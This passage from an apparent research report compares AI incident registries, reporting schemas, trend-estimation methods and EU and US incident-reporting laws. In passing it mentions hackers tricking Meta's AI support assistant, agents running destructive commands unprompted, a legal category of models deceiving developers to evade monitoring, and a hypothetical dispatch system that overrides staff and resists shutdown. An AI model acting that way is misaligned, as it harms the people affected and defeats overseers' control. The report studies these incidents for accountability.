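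A federation would let registries keep useful differences, such as AIID's test for whether AI contributed to a harm, but they would still need to agree on when two records describe the same incident.

### Comparing the proposals

The table compares the five proposals that specify what a report should contain.

| Feature | OECD | CSET | Agarwal and Nene | Sidhu and colleagues | FLARE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
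| Identifier | None | Unclear | One per incident | One per incident, shared by its follow-up reports | One per report |
| System | Name and version; task; autonomy | Model cards, system cards and datasheets | Name, version, technology and purpose | Model name, version and type; intended and actual use | Product, model and version |
| Harm | Seven types | Type of harm and who was affected | Eight types | Seven types; numbers of users and non-users | Broad types with subtypes, based on AIAAIC's |
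| Severity | Five levels | Seven factors, without a scale | Four levels | None | Separate ratings for individuals and society |
| Cause | AI's role; links to data, model or other systems | Detailed categories | Four main types | Suspected factors | Factors that correspond to CWE types |
| Uncertainty | No field | Unclear | No field | Known, estimated or unknown | "Unknown" options |
| Link to a vulnerability | No field | Unclear | No field | No field | Fields that convert to CVE and CWE formats |

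The proposals cover harm in much more detail than how records relate to one another. FLARE-AI gives each report its own identifier, so two people who report the same event will create two identifiers. But if one person sends the same report to AIID and CERT/CC, its identifier could link the two resulting records, provided both organisations keep it.

Links to vulnerabilities are also scarce. If a dozen crashes involved the same software flaw, an editor using the OECD's criteria could mention its CVE number in the free text of each record. A search would find the number but wouldn't show whether the editor had cited the flaw as the cause of the crash or only for comparison.

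### One incident in two formats

In April 2026, hackers stole Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's AI support assistant. The table shows how an outside reporter could plausibly record the thefts in the OECD's format and in Sidhu and colleagues' template, and illustrates what information can be lost when converting between the two.

| Information | OECD entry | Sidhu and colleagues' entry | Problem in converting |
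|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | No field | Number from the receiving organisation | The OECD record loses the number |
| Date | April 2026, if the form accepts a month | Start: April 2026, estimated; detection and end: unknown | The OECD record loses the uncertainty and has no place for the other dates |
| System | Meta's AI support assistant | The same, but a model name and version are required | A product name ends up in a field for models |
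| Company | Meta | No field | The template loses the company, except in free text |
| Severity | Incident or serious incident | No field | The template loses the rating |
| Type of harm | Economic/property; reputational | Financial; reputational | The match is close, but a stolen account is more clearly a loss of property |
| AI's role or cause | "Overreliance and intentional misuse" | System issue; user behaviour | Neither entry makes clear that hackers acted deliberately |
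| Number affected | Unknown | Users: unknown; non-users: unknown | A later OECD total would not separate the two groups |

The date field in ETSI's version of the OECD format could affect matching because it takes a year, month and day. An editor who knows only the month has to leave this optional field blank or invent a day. Entering 1 April for an event on 30 April would introduce an error of 29 days, most of the 45-day window that Allmendinger and colleagues used to find matching records.

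The OECD's entry for AI's role groups relying too much on AI, such as trusting a wrong medical answer, with misusing it, such as for hacking. The framework has a separate checkbox for use in an "unintended/wrongful way", but that also combines accidents with misuse. Reporters can only make the distinction by explaining it in words.

Harm types convert better from Sidhu and colleagues' format to the OECD's than the other way. Physical, psychological, reputational and environmental harm have the same names in both formats. Sidhu and colleagues' categories for discrimination and privacy both fit under the OECD's human rights category, but a program would need more information to convert a human rights entry back.

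A language model could repair some of these losses by finding details in the description, like Meta's name, and putting them in the right fields. But it can't recover details that the reporter never entered, so a common schema is most useful for ensuring that reporters provide facts such as the company, product and date.

Longpre and colleagues say that FLARE-AI reports can be converted to and from the formats used by CVE, AVID, CERT/CC and CISA. However, converting a report to a shorter format and back loses some information. A CVE record of the Instagram flaw would identify the weakness in Meta's product but would not need to include who lost an account or what the hackers did with it. FLARE-AI partly avoids this problem by including the original report in its JSON-LD file, which a recipient can keep alongside its own version.

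### Obstacles to a shared form

A shared form reduces work for someone who would otherwise fill in several, but it can increase work for someone who would have sent a short email to one company. FLARE-AI's six required fields and the OECD's seven keep this burden low, though two complete reports may then have few optional details in common. Agarwal and Nene's schema is more detailed, but it includes fields for facts that journalists and victims often lack.

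Early reports are especially likely to be incomplete. The OECD's template requires a severity rating but has no separate way to mark it as provisional. If a reporter calls an event an "incident" and someone later dies, the registry needs to update the rating without counting the new report as a second event. Sidhu and colleagues' template would allow this by linking the reports. The two templates could be combined by adding three fields to the OECD's: an identifier, a report type and a mark for uncertainty.

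The cause of a failure is harder to report. Academic researchers told the FLARE-AI team that reporters often can't know whether training data, user feedback or hidden instructions led to a failure, especially in a company's closed system. A form that required an answer would produce guesses, which might look like findings once a registry charted them.

Confidentiality also limits what registries can share. ETSI requires the submitter's details, including a physical address and a usable email address. FLARE-AI allows anonymous reports, which can't become complete ETSI records unless another organisation submits them. Anonymous submitters accounted for 96 of AIID's 657 incidents (15 per cent) in May 2024. AIID could give its own details as the submitter's, but readers would then need to know that it had forwarded the report and not witnessed the event.

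Under the FLARE-AI proposal, incident databases would receive only public information, while developers would receive the full technical details. This would help prevent a public registry from exposing a flaw before the developer has fixed it. However, two organisations could then hold different versions of the same report, and someone comparing them later might mistake a withheld detail for a missing one. A field could mark withheld details as confidential, just as Sidhu and colleagues' template marks facts as unknown.

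Every shared format also needs maintenance. FLARE-AI classifies flaws with OWASP's regularly updated lists, and anyone who adopts FLARE-AI's open-source code can substitute another taxonomy. This keeps the form current, but two adopters who make different changes will again have incompatible labels. Each record should therefore include the version of every taxonomy it uses. ETSI's specification includes a version number for the overall format, but it may soon need revision because ISO's draft already has seven more elements than the OECD framework on which ETSI's specification is based.

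### Who uses them

The OECD framework has the strongest official support. Longpre and colleagues report that some countries, including the Netherlands, use it to share information internally. In its draft guidance on reporting serious incidents, the European Commission also says it intends to align with the framework and with AIM, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. This is weaker than adoption, since national authorities could still collect different fields.

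So far, only ETSI's format has become a formal technical specification, published in March 2026. Companies and governments can now cite it, but publication doesn't oblige them to use it. ISO lists the international version, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Data elements for reporting AI system incidents*, as a project under development, and a working group has prepared a draft.

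The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, is drafting a narrower standard that defines a machine-readable schema for AI incidents in broadband cable networks, such as a fault in automated network management. ITU (2026) lists a proposed revision from India's Ministry of Communications, where Agarwal works. The draft's title closely resembles that of his and Nene's paper, so their schema may have influenced it, although the ITU doesn't mention a connection in its listing.

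| Proposal | Formal status | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| OECD's 29 criteria | OECD framework; ETSI specification; ISO/IEC draft | Internal use by some countries, including the Netherlands |
| CSET's components | Research proposal | ETSI cites them as a source; no known use as a reporting form |
| Agarwal and Nene's schema | Research proposal | None confirmed; a similar ITU draft is under way |
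| AIID federation | Plan for a common identifier | Some sharing of records; AIID still uses its own numbers |
| Sidhu and colleagues' template | Research proposal from July 2026 | None known |
| FLARE-AI | Open-source form with a public demonstration | Several organisations have committed to connecting to it |

FLARE-AI is the most promising way to move reports between organisations because of its partners. Its designers worked with AIID, the OECD, CERT/CC, MITRE, Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and say that several of these have committed to connecting their systems. They have not yet measured whether the form increases the number of reports or speeds up fixes. A useful trial would count how many reports reach more than one organisation, how many recipients keep FLARE-AI's identifier, and how often people have to re-enter information.

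## Whether combined records can show trends

If registries adopted a common form and merged their records without duplicates, they would have a better count of recorded incidents. A rise in that count could still mean that AI had become more dangerous, that people were using it more, or that journalists had started paying attention. Analysts need information from outside the registries to find out which.

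### Three factors in one count

Mengesha and colleagues identify three factors that a raw count combines. As a formula:

Recorded incidents = reporting propensity × exposure × harm per unit of exposure

Reporting propensity is the share of harms that end up in a registry. Exposure can be the number of chatbot conversations, miles driven or loans decided, depending on the harm. People who ask whether AI is becoming safer usually want to know the rate of harm per unit of exposure.

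Suppose people use a system a million times in a year, one use in 10,000 causes harm, and a registry records a tenth of the harms. That makes 100 harms and 10 records. The next year there are 20 records. If reporting has risen by half, to 15 per cent, the 20 records represent about 133 harms. If use has also doubled, to two million, there is now one harm per 15,000 uses. The count has doubled, but harm per use has fallen by a third:

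2 ÷ (1.5 × 2) = 0.67

Other combinations would produce the same doubling:

| Reporting | Exposure | Harm per use |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Doubled |
| Doubled | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Up by half | Doubled | Down by a third |
| Down by half | Doubled | Doubled |

The share of harms that a registry records can change quickly because each harm must pass several filters, from being detected to meeting the registry's definition, and the effects of these filters multiply. If there were six filters and each passed half of the harms that reached it, the registry would record 1.6 per cent of all harms. If each passed 60 per cent, the registry would record 4.7 per cent, and its count would triple with no change in harm.

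A constant bias affects trends much less than totals. If a registry always misses 90 per cent of harms, a doubling of its count still reflects a doubling of harm. Mengesha and colleagues therefore put more trust in comparisons between two periods than in absolute numbers. But coverage can change. An analysis on the AI Incident Database's blog found that reports about self-driving cars grew rapidly after 2018 while reports about robots declined significantly, and suggested that journalists had changed their focus. Editors also affect coverage, as AIID's cluster of Kosovo incidents shows.

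### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for comparing two periods. The method starts with a precise question in a format they call SORT, adapted from one doctors use for clinical questions. Their main example concerns chatbots and self-harm.

| Part of the question | What it specifies | In the chatbot example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what is at risk | Conversations between US users and AI chatbots |
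| Opportunity | What exposes them to the harm | The user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Risk event | The harm to count | The chatbot encourages these thoughts or acts, or fails to discourage them |
| Timeframe | The period of observation | Each calendar year, comparing 2024 with 2025 |

The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure for each period, preferably from an authoritative source such as compulsory crash reports. If there isn't one, the analyst combines partial sources, and if those are too weak, asks experts for a plausible range. If the experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst abstains. Mengesha and colleagues treat an abstention as a finding because it identifies a harm that nobody can currently track.

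If the estimates are good enough, their direction places the question in one of four trajectories:

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Urgent investigation, possibly regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Continued monitoring |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protection for those still exposed |
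| Receding | Falling | Falling | Continuation of current measures |

These labels don't measure total harm, which can grow even under "mitigating" if exposure rises faster than harm per use falls. The method also compares only the totals for two periods, so it can miss a sharp rise and fall within one of them.

The analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means the true value has a 95 per cent chance of lying between half and twice the estimate. A computer draws many random values from these ranges and classifies each result. If the logarithm of the change is within 0.05 of zero, or roughly 5 per cent either way, it treats the trend as flat and the result as unclassifiable.

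### Chatbots and self-harm

In the matching AIID entries that Mengesha and colleagues found, the count of harms rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, and two broad reports account for nearly the whole increase. Of the other ten matching entries for 2025, six describe individual people, three describe safety tests in which researchers elicited harmful responses, and one summarises a wider problem.

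Even the rise in individual cases, from two to six, is weak evidence of a trend, because lawsuits over chatbots and suicide were attracting attention at the time. The researchers' software is not supposed to report a trend if either period has fewer than three matches, and 2024 has only two.

They therefore estimated harm from other sources, in three steps:

1. They combined ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic to chatbots and the share of its users in the United States. This gave about 34 million weekly US chatbot users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
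2. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying this to all chatbots gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. They multiplied these by OpenAI's rates of undesirable responses, which fell as it updated its models. This gave about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

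Harm rose by a factor of 1.7 while exposure tripled. The share of relevant conversations that went wrong fell from 60 per cent to about 33 per cent, so Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as mitigating, with medium confidence.

These estimates also show how much reporting can distort a count. AIID recorded two harms in 2024, about one in 1.2 million of the estimated total, and between one in 400 and one in 36 in 2025. Recorded harm grew at least 5,000-fold while estimated harm less than doubled, so almost all of the apparent increase came from changes in what the records covered.

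The researchers gave their harm estimates an uncertainty factor of 2 and their exposure estimates a factor of 1.5. With these inputs, harm per conversation falls in about 82 per cent of random draws and rises in about 14 per cent. The method counts only the difference, roughly 68 per cent, as evidence of a direction. The final weights are 58.6 per cent for mitigating, 31.6 per cent for unclassifiable and 9.8 per cent for escalating.

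The draws treat errors in harm and exposure as independent, but Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm from exposure. If they overestimated the number of users in 2025, both totals would be too high by the same proportion, so the rate of harm would not change. The classification depends much more on whether OpenAI's response rates are accurate and apply to other chatbots.

Other chatbots had around 40 per cent of users by the end of 2025. If they had handled 40 per cent of that year's conversations and had not improved at all, the overall rate would have been about 44 per cent, still well below 60. The number of conversations involving harm would have risen to about 5.3 million instead of 4 million. The direction of change is therefore the same even under a fairly pessimistic assumption about OpenAI's competitors.

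The OpenAI figures are harder to check because the company assessed its own models. It used "challenging" conversations, so applying the rates to every relevant conversation may overstate the total harm. The figures also exclude the models it offered in early 2024. An average across all users could hide a worse trend among teenagers, who feature in most of the prominent suicide cases and often use chatbots that play a character. Mengesha and colleagues suggest studying these groups separately.

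### Where the method works and where it abstains

The same researchers applied their method to several other harms, with very different success.

| Harm | Change in harm | Change in exposure | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undesirable chatbot responses about self-harm | 1.7 times | 3 times | Mitigating (58.6%) |
| Crashes of automated vehicles | 1.9 times | 3.3 times | Mitigating (91%) |
| AI-assisted data breaches at large financial organisations | Unclear | Unclear | Unclassifiable |
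| Wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors | Unclear | Rising, by an uncertain amount | Unclassifiable |
| Losses to deepfake investment scams | Probably rising | Probably rising | Unclassifiable |

The result for automated vehicles is the most reliable. US rules require manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes, and the regulator had 537 relevant reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the vehicles drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles.

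The mileage for 2025 is partly a guess, because the researchers scaled it up from figures published by Waymo, the largest operator. They averaged two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49 and 68 per cent. The lower share would give a rate of about 4.4 crashes per million miles and the higher one about 7.5, both below the rate for 2024.

For financial organisations, it was unclear even whether harm was rising or falling. In Verizon's annual reports, data breaches at large organisations fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The organisation's size was unknown in most cases, and nobody knows how many attacks failed.

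AIID's records on facial recognition differ from those of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). AIID had six matching incidents in both 2022 and 2024, but the estimated number of wrongful arrests in them rose from 6 to between 15 and 71. The ACLU documented two cases in each of those years. To calculate a rate, researchers would also need to know how often police search for a face, but nobody systematically counts searches by state and local forces.

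Records of deepfake scams are incomplete. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, but its report had no section on AI until the 2025 edition. Old surveys suggest that only about 5 per cent of victims of mass-market fraud complain to an authority or a consumer organisation. Failed attempts are also part of the exposure, but scammers don't report them.

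Both classifiable cases relied on figures from companies, an industry association or a regulator. AIID supplied a minimum for harm in the chatbot case, but it was so far below the main estimate that it hardly affected the result. Mengesha and colleagues found registries more useful for choosing a question and understanding how a harm happens. Better incident data would make the minimum more informative, but the other three cases would still lack a usable measure of exposure.

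### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues designed the Agent Incident Registry with these limits in mind. They searched 17 kinds of source, including other incident databases, security advisories, court records and academic demonstrations. Each record has a source and a supporting word-for-word quotation. The team held back another 52 leads because they could not retrieve any support for them.

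A second person checked every record and label but could see the original labels, so the team does not report how well two people labeling independently would have agreed. The team's employer sells security products for AI agents, which the team acknowledges as a conflict of interest.

The registry separates how a case became public from whether anyone suffered real harm:

| How the case became public | Records | Records with real harm |
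|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt observed in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosure | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that the overall share of cases that caused harm, 38 per cent, mainly reflects how cases reached the public. If security researchers disclosed another 200 vulnerabilities and two of them caused harm, the share would drop to 27 per cent.

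A few prolific sources have a similar effect. The team's main analysis covers 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of these (24 per cent) involve real harm. The team then removed the largest sources to see how much that percentage depended on them.

| Records included | Records with real harm | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 336 | 81 | 24% |
| Without the largest source | 81 of 261 | 31% |
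| Without the ten largest sources | 67 of 166 | 40% |

The largest source is an independent security research site that contributed 75 records, none of which involve real harm. The ten largest sources contributed half of all records, and only 8 per cent of those records involve real harm. Without these ten sources the share is 40 per cent, but that figure is no more accurate, because it describes only the sources that remain. The difference shows that one researcher could create an apparent trend by publishing more or by stopping.

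The mix of sources also affects comparisons between kinds of agent. In the main analysis, real harm occurred in 8 per cent of records about assistants and 54 per cent of those about fully autonomous systems. However, records about autonomous systems more often come from attacks and failures in actual use, while those about assistants mostly come from vulnerability disclosures and demonstrations. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full registry so that every group had the same mix of disclosure routes, the shares were 42 per cent for assistants and 45 per cent for fully autonomous systems. Autonomy may still increase risk, but these records are not enough to establish that it does.

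The registry is better suited to finding failures that safety tests miss. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for AI agents. Every InjecAgent case involves an attacker, but 92 of the registry's records describe failures without one, such as an agent running a destructive command on its own. A test designer can use this comparison without knowing how often such failures happen.

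### The delay between a harm and its record

A trend can also appear in the wrong year. Allmendinger and colleagues could establish when the harm began for only 4,276 of their 9,001 merged incidents. Among incidents with both dates, the harm began a median of 117 days before the registry's date, and the delay for the middle half ranged from 5 to 485 days.

If harms began evenly throughout the year and every record followed exactly 117 days later, about a third of the records would be dated the following year. At that median delay, the effect of a safety update in early August would not appear in the records until early December. A quarter of the records have a delay of more than 485 days, long enough for a harm that began late in one year to be dated two calendar years later.

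The delay also makes the newest figures incomplete if analysts sort incidents by when the harm began. Many harms that began in the last three months, for example, don't have records yet, so the chart would dip at the end even if the rate of harm were constant.

Imprecise dates create a smaller distortion. When only the year is known, Allmendinger and colleagues use 1 January, and they warn that this raises first-quarter totals. Their main results compare types of harm and don't estimate how fast harm is growing, so they hold under either dating method. If the analysis used only record dates, 47 per cent of the incidents matched to company filings would count as undisclosed, compared with 50 per cent in the main analysis.

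### The curves of AIID and AIM

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), shows steep rises in the number of incidents in both registries. AIID had fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022. It had 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55 per cent. Booth (2026), reporting for TIME, gives a similar growth rate of 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024.

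AIM recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, its highest monthly total, and averaged 326 a month over six months. The six-month average is about eleven times AIID's monthly average for 2025. Stanford HAI gives annual totals for AIID but monthly ones for AIM, so the two growth rates can't be compared directly. AIID's totals for past years also change as its editors add older incidents.

Both registries depend on the news, so their two curves don't independently confirm that AI is causing more harm. AIM's four-day limit on grouping articles can also turn continued coverage of one event into extra entries. Removing those duplicates would lower AIM's curve but wouldn't show how much of the remaining rise came from greater use of AI.

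Comparing incidents with all news about AI is one way to allow for media attention. The OECD says on AIM's website that incidents have been getting more attention but have fallen as a share of AI news. This makes the rise look less alarming, but the amount of AI news is a poor measure of exposure because a product launch can generate thousands of articles before anyone uses the product.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes and identifies those whose share of coverage is increasing, intermittent or declining. A declining share doesn't mean fewer incidents. A theme that falls from 20 per cent of 1,000 reports to 15 per cent of 2,000 has grown from 200 reports to 300.

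Surveys can show what share of organisations had an incident, which counts of news reports can't. In a survey of businesses by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, 8 per cent of organisations reported an AI incident in 2024 and the same share did in 2025. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 per cent. This suggests that affected companies had more incidents, but that the share of companies affected didn't grow. AIID's total can't distinguish between these two kinds of change. However, companies may not notice or admit every incident, and the survey doesn't measure how much AI each one used.

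### What a common schema would fix

A common schema would remove some of these errors and make others easier to see. It would help least with missing exposure data and harms that news outlets never report.

| Source of error | What a common schema would do |
|---|---|
| Registries count harms and hazards differently | Let analysts separate them, if editors judge harm consistently |
| Several records describe one event | Make matches easier through shared identifiers and dates |
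| Some dates refer to the harm and others to the news | Remove the confusion by using separate fields, though many start dates would remain unknown |
| Records mix real harm with demonstrations | Separate them, as the Agent Incident Registry does |
| Editors leave optional labels blank | Fill more gaps, but only where the facts are available |
| A few sources supply many of the records | Make the imbalance visible without correcting it |
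| Journalists overlook some places and kinds of harm | Nothing directly |
| Nobody knows how much people use a system | Nothing |

Making a field compulsory doesn't always supply the missing information. Krawczyk and colleagues found that AIID's basic fields are nearly always complete, unlike its optional classifications. Editors could fill in many of the missing classifications from existing reports. But of the 3,828 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues classified as malicious use, 1,706 have no named company behind the AI system, and requiring editors to name one would not help when they can't tell which tool a scammer used.

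An incident form cannot collect exposure data, because most exposure consists of uses in which nothing went wrong, and nobody reports those. The figures have to come from companies, surveys or regulators, in units that fit each harm, such as miles driven for vehicles and searches run for facial recognition.

Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA's voluntary reporting system for air safety combines multiple reports of the same event, but that NASA says the reports can't be used to estimate total frequency or a stable trend. Even a single registry with one set of rules has this problem if people choose whether to report.

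Some trends can be measured without exposure data, such as how many people use AI, because the incidents themselves are the denominator. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the share of matched incidents whose type of risk was missing from company filings fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. Merging the registries gave them more cases for this comparison. The result could still shift if journalists began to cover different harms.

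Introducing a common schema could create a false trend. If a form makes reporting easier, or sends one report to several registries, the count will rise even if harm does not. The OECD also plans to add public submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions to AIM, which would bring in harms that news outlets did not report. Registries could limit the confusion by labelling each record with how it arrived and continuing to publish a separate count from the old sources.

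## What the differences mean for regulators and other users

Registries learn about most AI harms from the news, but regulators can require companies to report them. A company can supply facts that journalists rarely have, such as which version of a model it was running and when it first noticed a problem. The European Union and California already have laws that require some of these reports, and New York's will take effect in 2027. According to Mengesha and colleagues, no other jurisdiction required or even encouraged AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026.

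### What companies must report

The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents". Sidhu and colleagues quote the definition, which covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

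This is close to the OECD's definition of an incident, but with a higher threshold for most harms. It also excludes near misses and doesn't separately mention labour rights, intellectual property or harm to communities.

Two duties in the Act use this definition. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education or policing. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most powerful ones. The Article 55 duty also covers harm that a model causes during its development, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115*.

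California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. They must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
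- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

Only the fourth can require a report when nobody has been harmed.

| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: models with systemic risk | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The system's provider | The model's provider | The frontier developer |
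| To whom | The market surveillance authority in the country where the incident occurred | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another appropriate authority in an emergency |
| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
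| Must reports be published? | No | No | No |
| In force in December 2026? | Formally, but probably without effect yet | Yes | Yes |

New York's RAISE Act will use California's definition of a safety incident. An earlier version of the act set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Mengesha and colleagues note that both states' laws apply to only a handful of developers and don't require public disclosure.

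### The EU's delayed timetable

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date for reports about high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

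Article 73 is not among the postponed provisions. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended text, under which the Act has applied generally since 2 August 2026. But the reporting duty probably covers no systems until the classification rules apply.

Even after that, coverage will grow slowly. The Act will cover high-risk systems already on the market only if their designs change significantly, although providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The number of reports could therefore rise for years as companies replace old systems, even if AI caused no more harm than before.

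Some industries also have their own reporting channels. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the AI Act requires an extra report for AI in financial services only when an incident involves fundamental rights. Machinery will have separate rules, due by August 2028, that reflect Article 73. An analyst who counts only AI Act reports could therefore miss a bank's system failure or an injury caused by a factory robot.

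The duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, but developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the postponement doesn't affect these obligations. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

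Each EU reporting duty has its own template. The European Commission published the template for general-purpose models in November 2025, and its fields follow the EU's code of practice for these models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The template for high-risk systems is the Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025). The Commission published it alongside draft guidance, which it had not finalised by late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

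The high-risk template would solve some of the problems of news-based registries. It has separate fields for when the incident happened, when someone detected it and when the company realised it had to report it. The receiving authority gives the incident a reference number, and the company marks each report as initial, follow-up or final. Late news coverage can create duplicates in AIM, but these details would make a later company report less likely to do so.

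Some countries aren't ready to receive reports. The Future of Privacy Forum found that several EU member states still had not appointed the authorities they needed, almost a year after the deadline.

### The same cases under each law

Four cases show how little the EU and Californian duties overlap. The answers follow from the wording of the laws, but a regulator or court could decide differently.

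| Case | EU: high-risk systems, once the rules apply | EU: models with systemic risk | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring system unlawfully rejects women | Yes | Only if a covered model caused it | No |
| A model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, and nobody is harmed | No | No | Yes, if this materially increases catastrophic risk |
| Hackers steal Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant | Probably not, since customer support isn't normally high-risk | Open: depends on the model and on whether the harm is serious enough | No |
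| A person dies by suicide after a chatbot encourages it | Probably not | Probably, if a covered model contributed | No |

AIID could record all of these cases if they became public, though it would probably classify the deception case as an issue rather than an incident. Researchers who used only legally required reports would see discrimination in Europe and deceptive models in California. This pattern would result from the laws rather than from where the problems occur.

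It can also be unclear whether an event meets the EU's definition. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, suggests that the EU AI Act may not have required a report that OpenAI submitted. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was reportable, but that future incidents may not be. One unsure company may report to be safe while another does not, so two similar events could leave different records under the same law.

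### One event and up to five reports

Suppose a Californian company develops a frontier model, and a separate European company uses it in a system that ranks emergency calls in France and Germany. The system overrides the dispatchers, keeps running when they try to shut it down, and delays ambulances. One person dies in each country.

The table shows which reports would result if this happened in December 2026 and if it happened in late 2028 with a newly launched system. It assumes that the US laws cover deaths abroad and that the dispatchers' failure to stop the system counts as a loss of control of the model.

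| Report to | Submitted by | December 2026 | Late 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French authority | The European company | No | Yes |
| German authority | The European company | No | Yes |
| EU AI Office | The Californian company | Yes | Yes |
| California | The Californian company | Yes | Yes |
| New York | The Californian company | No | Yes |

By late 2028, one event could produce five reports from two companies. The French and German authorities would each assign their own reference number, and the laws' definitions and deadlines would not connect those numbers to the reports in the United States.

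The number of EU recipients would depend partly on who owned the European company. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office alone supervises a system if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. Exceptions apply, especially where a sector has its own regulator. If the Californian company had built the emergency-call system itself, the AI Office might receive all the EU reports.

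Someone with all five reports could match them easily, because the reports would name the companies and give exact dates. This would be far simpler than matching thousands of news-based records, as Allmendinger and colleagues had to do. But the regulators have no duty to pool the reports.

The amended Act improves sharing within a country. An equality body, for example, can ask the market surveillance authority for information it needs, and the authority must provide it in a machine-readable format. But under the amendments, when the AI Office investigates AI systems with its new powers, it may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the Act.

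A public registry would probably learn of the deaths from French and German newspapers. Regulators could then add the registry's incident number to their own files, but the public could not get from the registry's entry to those files. The one exception is that the AI Office must publish its decisions when it finds that a company under its supervision broke the rules or when it makes a company's commitments binding. These decisions must name the parties and give the main content, so a registry could link to them, but many reported incidents will never lead to one.

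### What users say they need

Between January and April 2026, Mengesha and colleagues consulted 42 people who work on AI risk and safety, 31 by video interview and 11 in writing. They also surveyed 44 people, 29 of whom had taken part in the consultations. Participants came from finance, consulting, universities, civil society, government and other sectors.

Many users tracked incidents through news alerts, personal contacts and occasional searches. Compliance teams at financial companies relied on informally shared news links. Apart from the trend estimates that the researchers were proposing, users most often asked for more incident data that they could filter and sort.

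People wanted this information for different reasons:

- Financial companies could use trends in their sector to justify security reviews and inform insurance decisions.
- Civil society groups wanted evidence to persuade decision-makers.
- Government staff said that even a minimum estimate of how common a harm is would help with risk assessments.
- An EU policy adviser said that a central source on changing risks would help with updates to the AI Act's code of practice.

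In the survey, 40 of the 44 respondents said better ways to estimate how incidents change over time were needed or greatly needed, and 41 said the same about severity. All but two said they would use the results on a dashboard if they could trust them. To trust them, they wanted a transparent method, clear criteria for inclusion, openness about gaps and bias, and consistency over time.

These answers probably overstate demand, because the researchers were asking about their own project and many respondents had already discussed it with them. Only five of the people consulted worked in government, too few to represent regulators.

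Mengesha and colleagues report that knowing which risks are increasing was among the tasks respondents found hardest. But in their published table, where 1 means "very hard" and 5 means "very easy", 23 of the 44 respondents chose 4 or 5 for this task and only 13 chose 1 or 2. Either the scale's labels are reversed or most respondents found the task fairly easy.

A shared schema would make it easier to filter and sort records from several registries, but would help much less with the trends people wanted most. The participants also thought about incidents differently, so a single set of categories might not suit them all.

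### What company filings revealed

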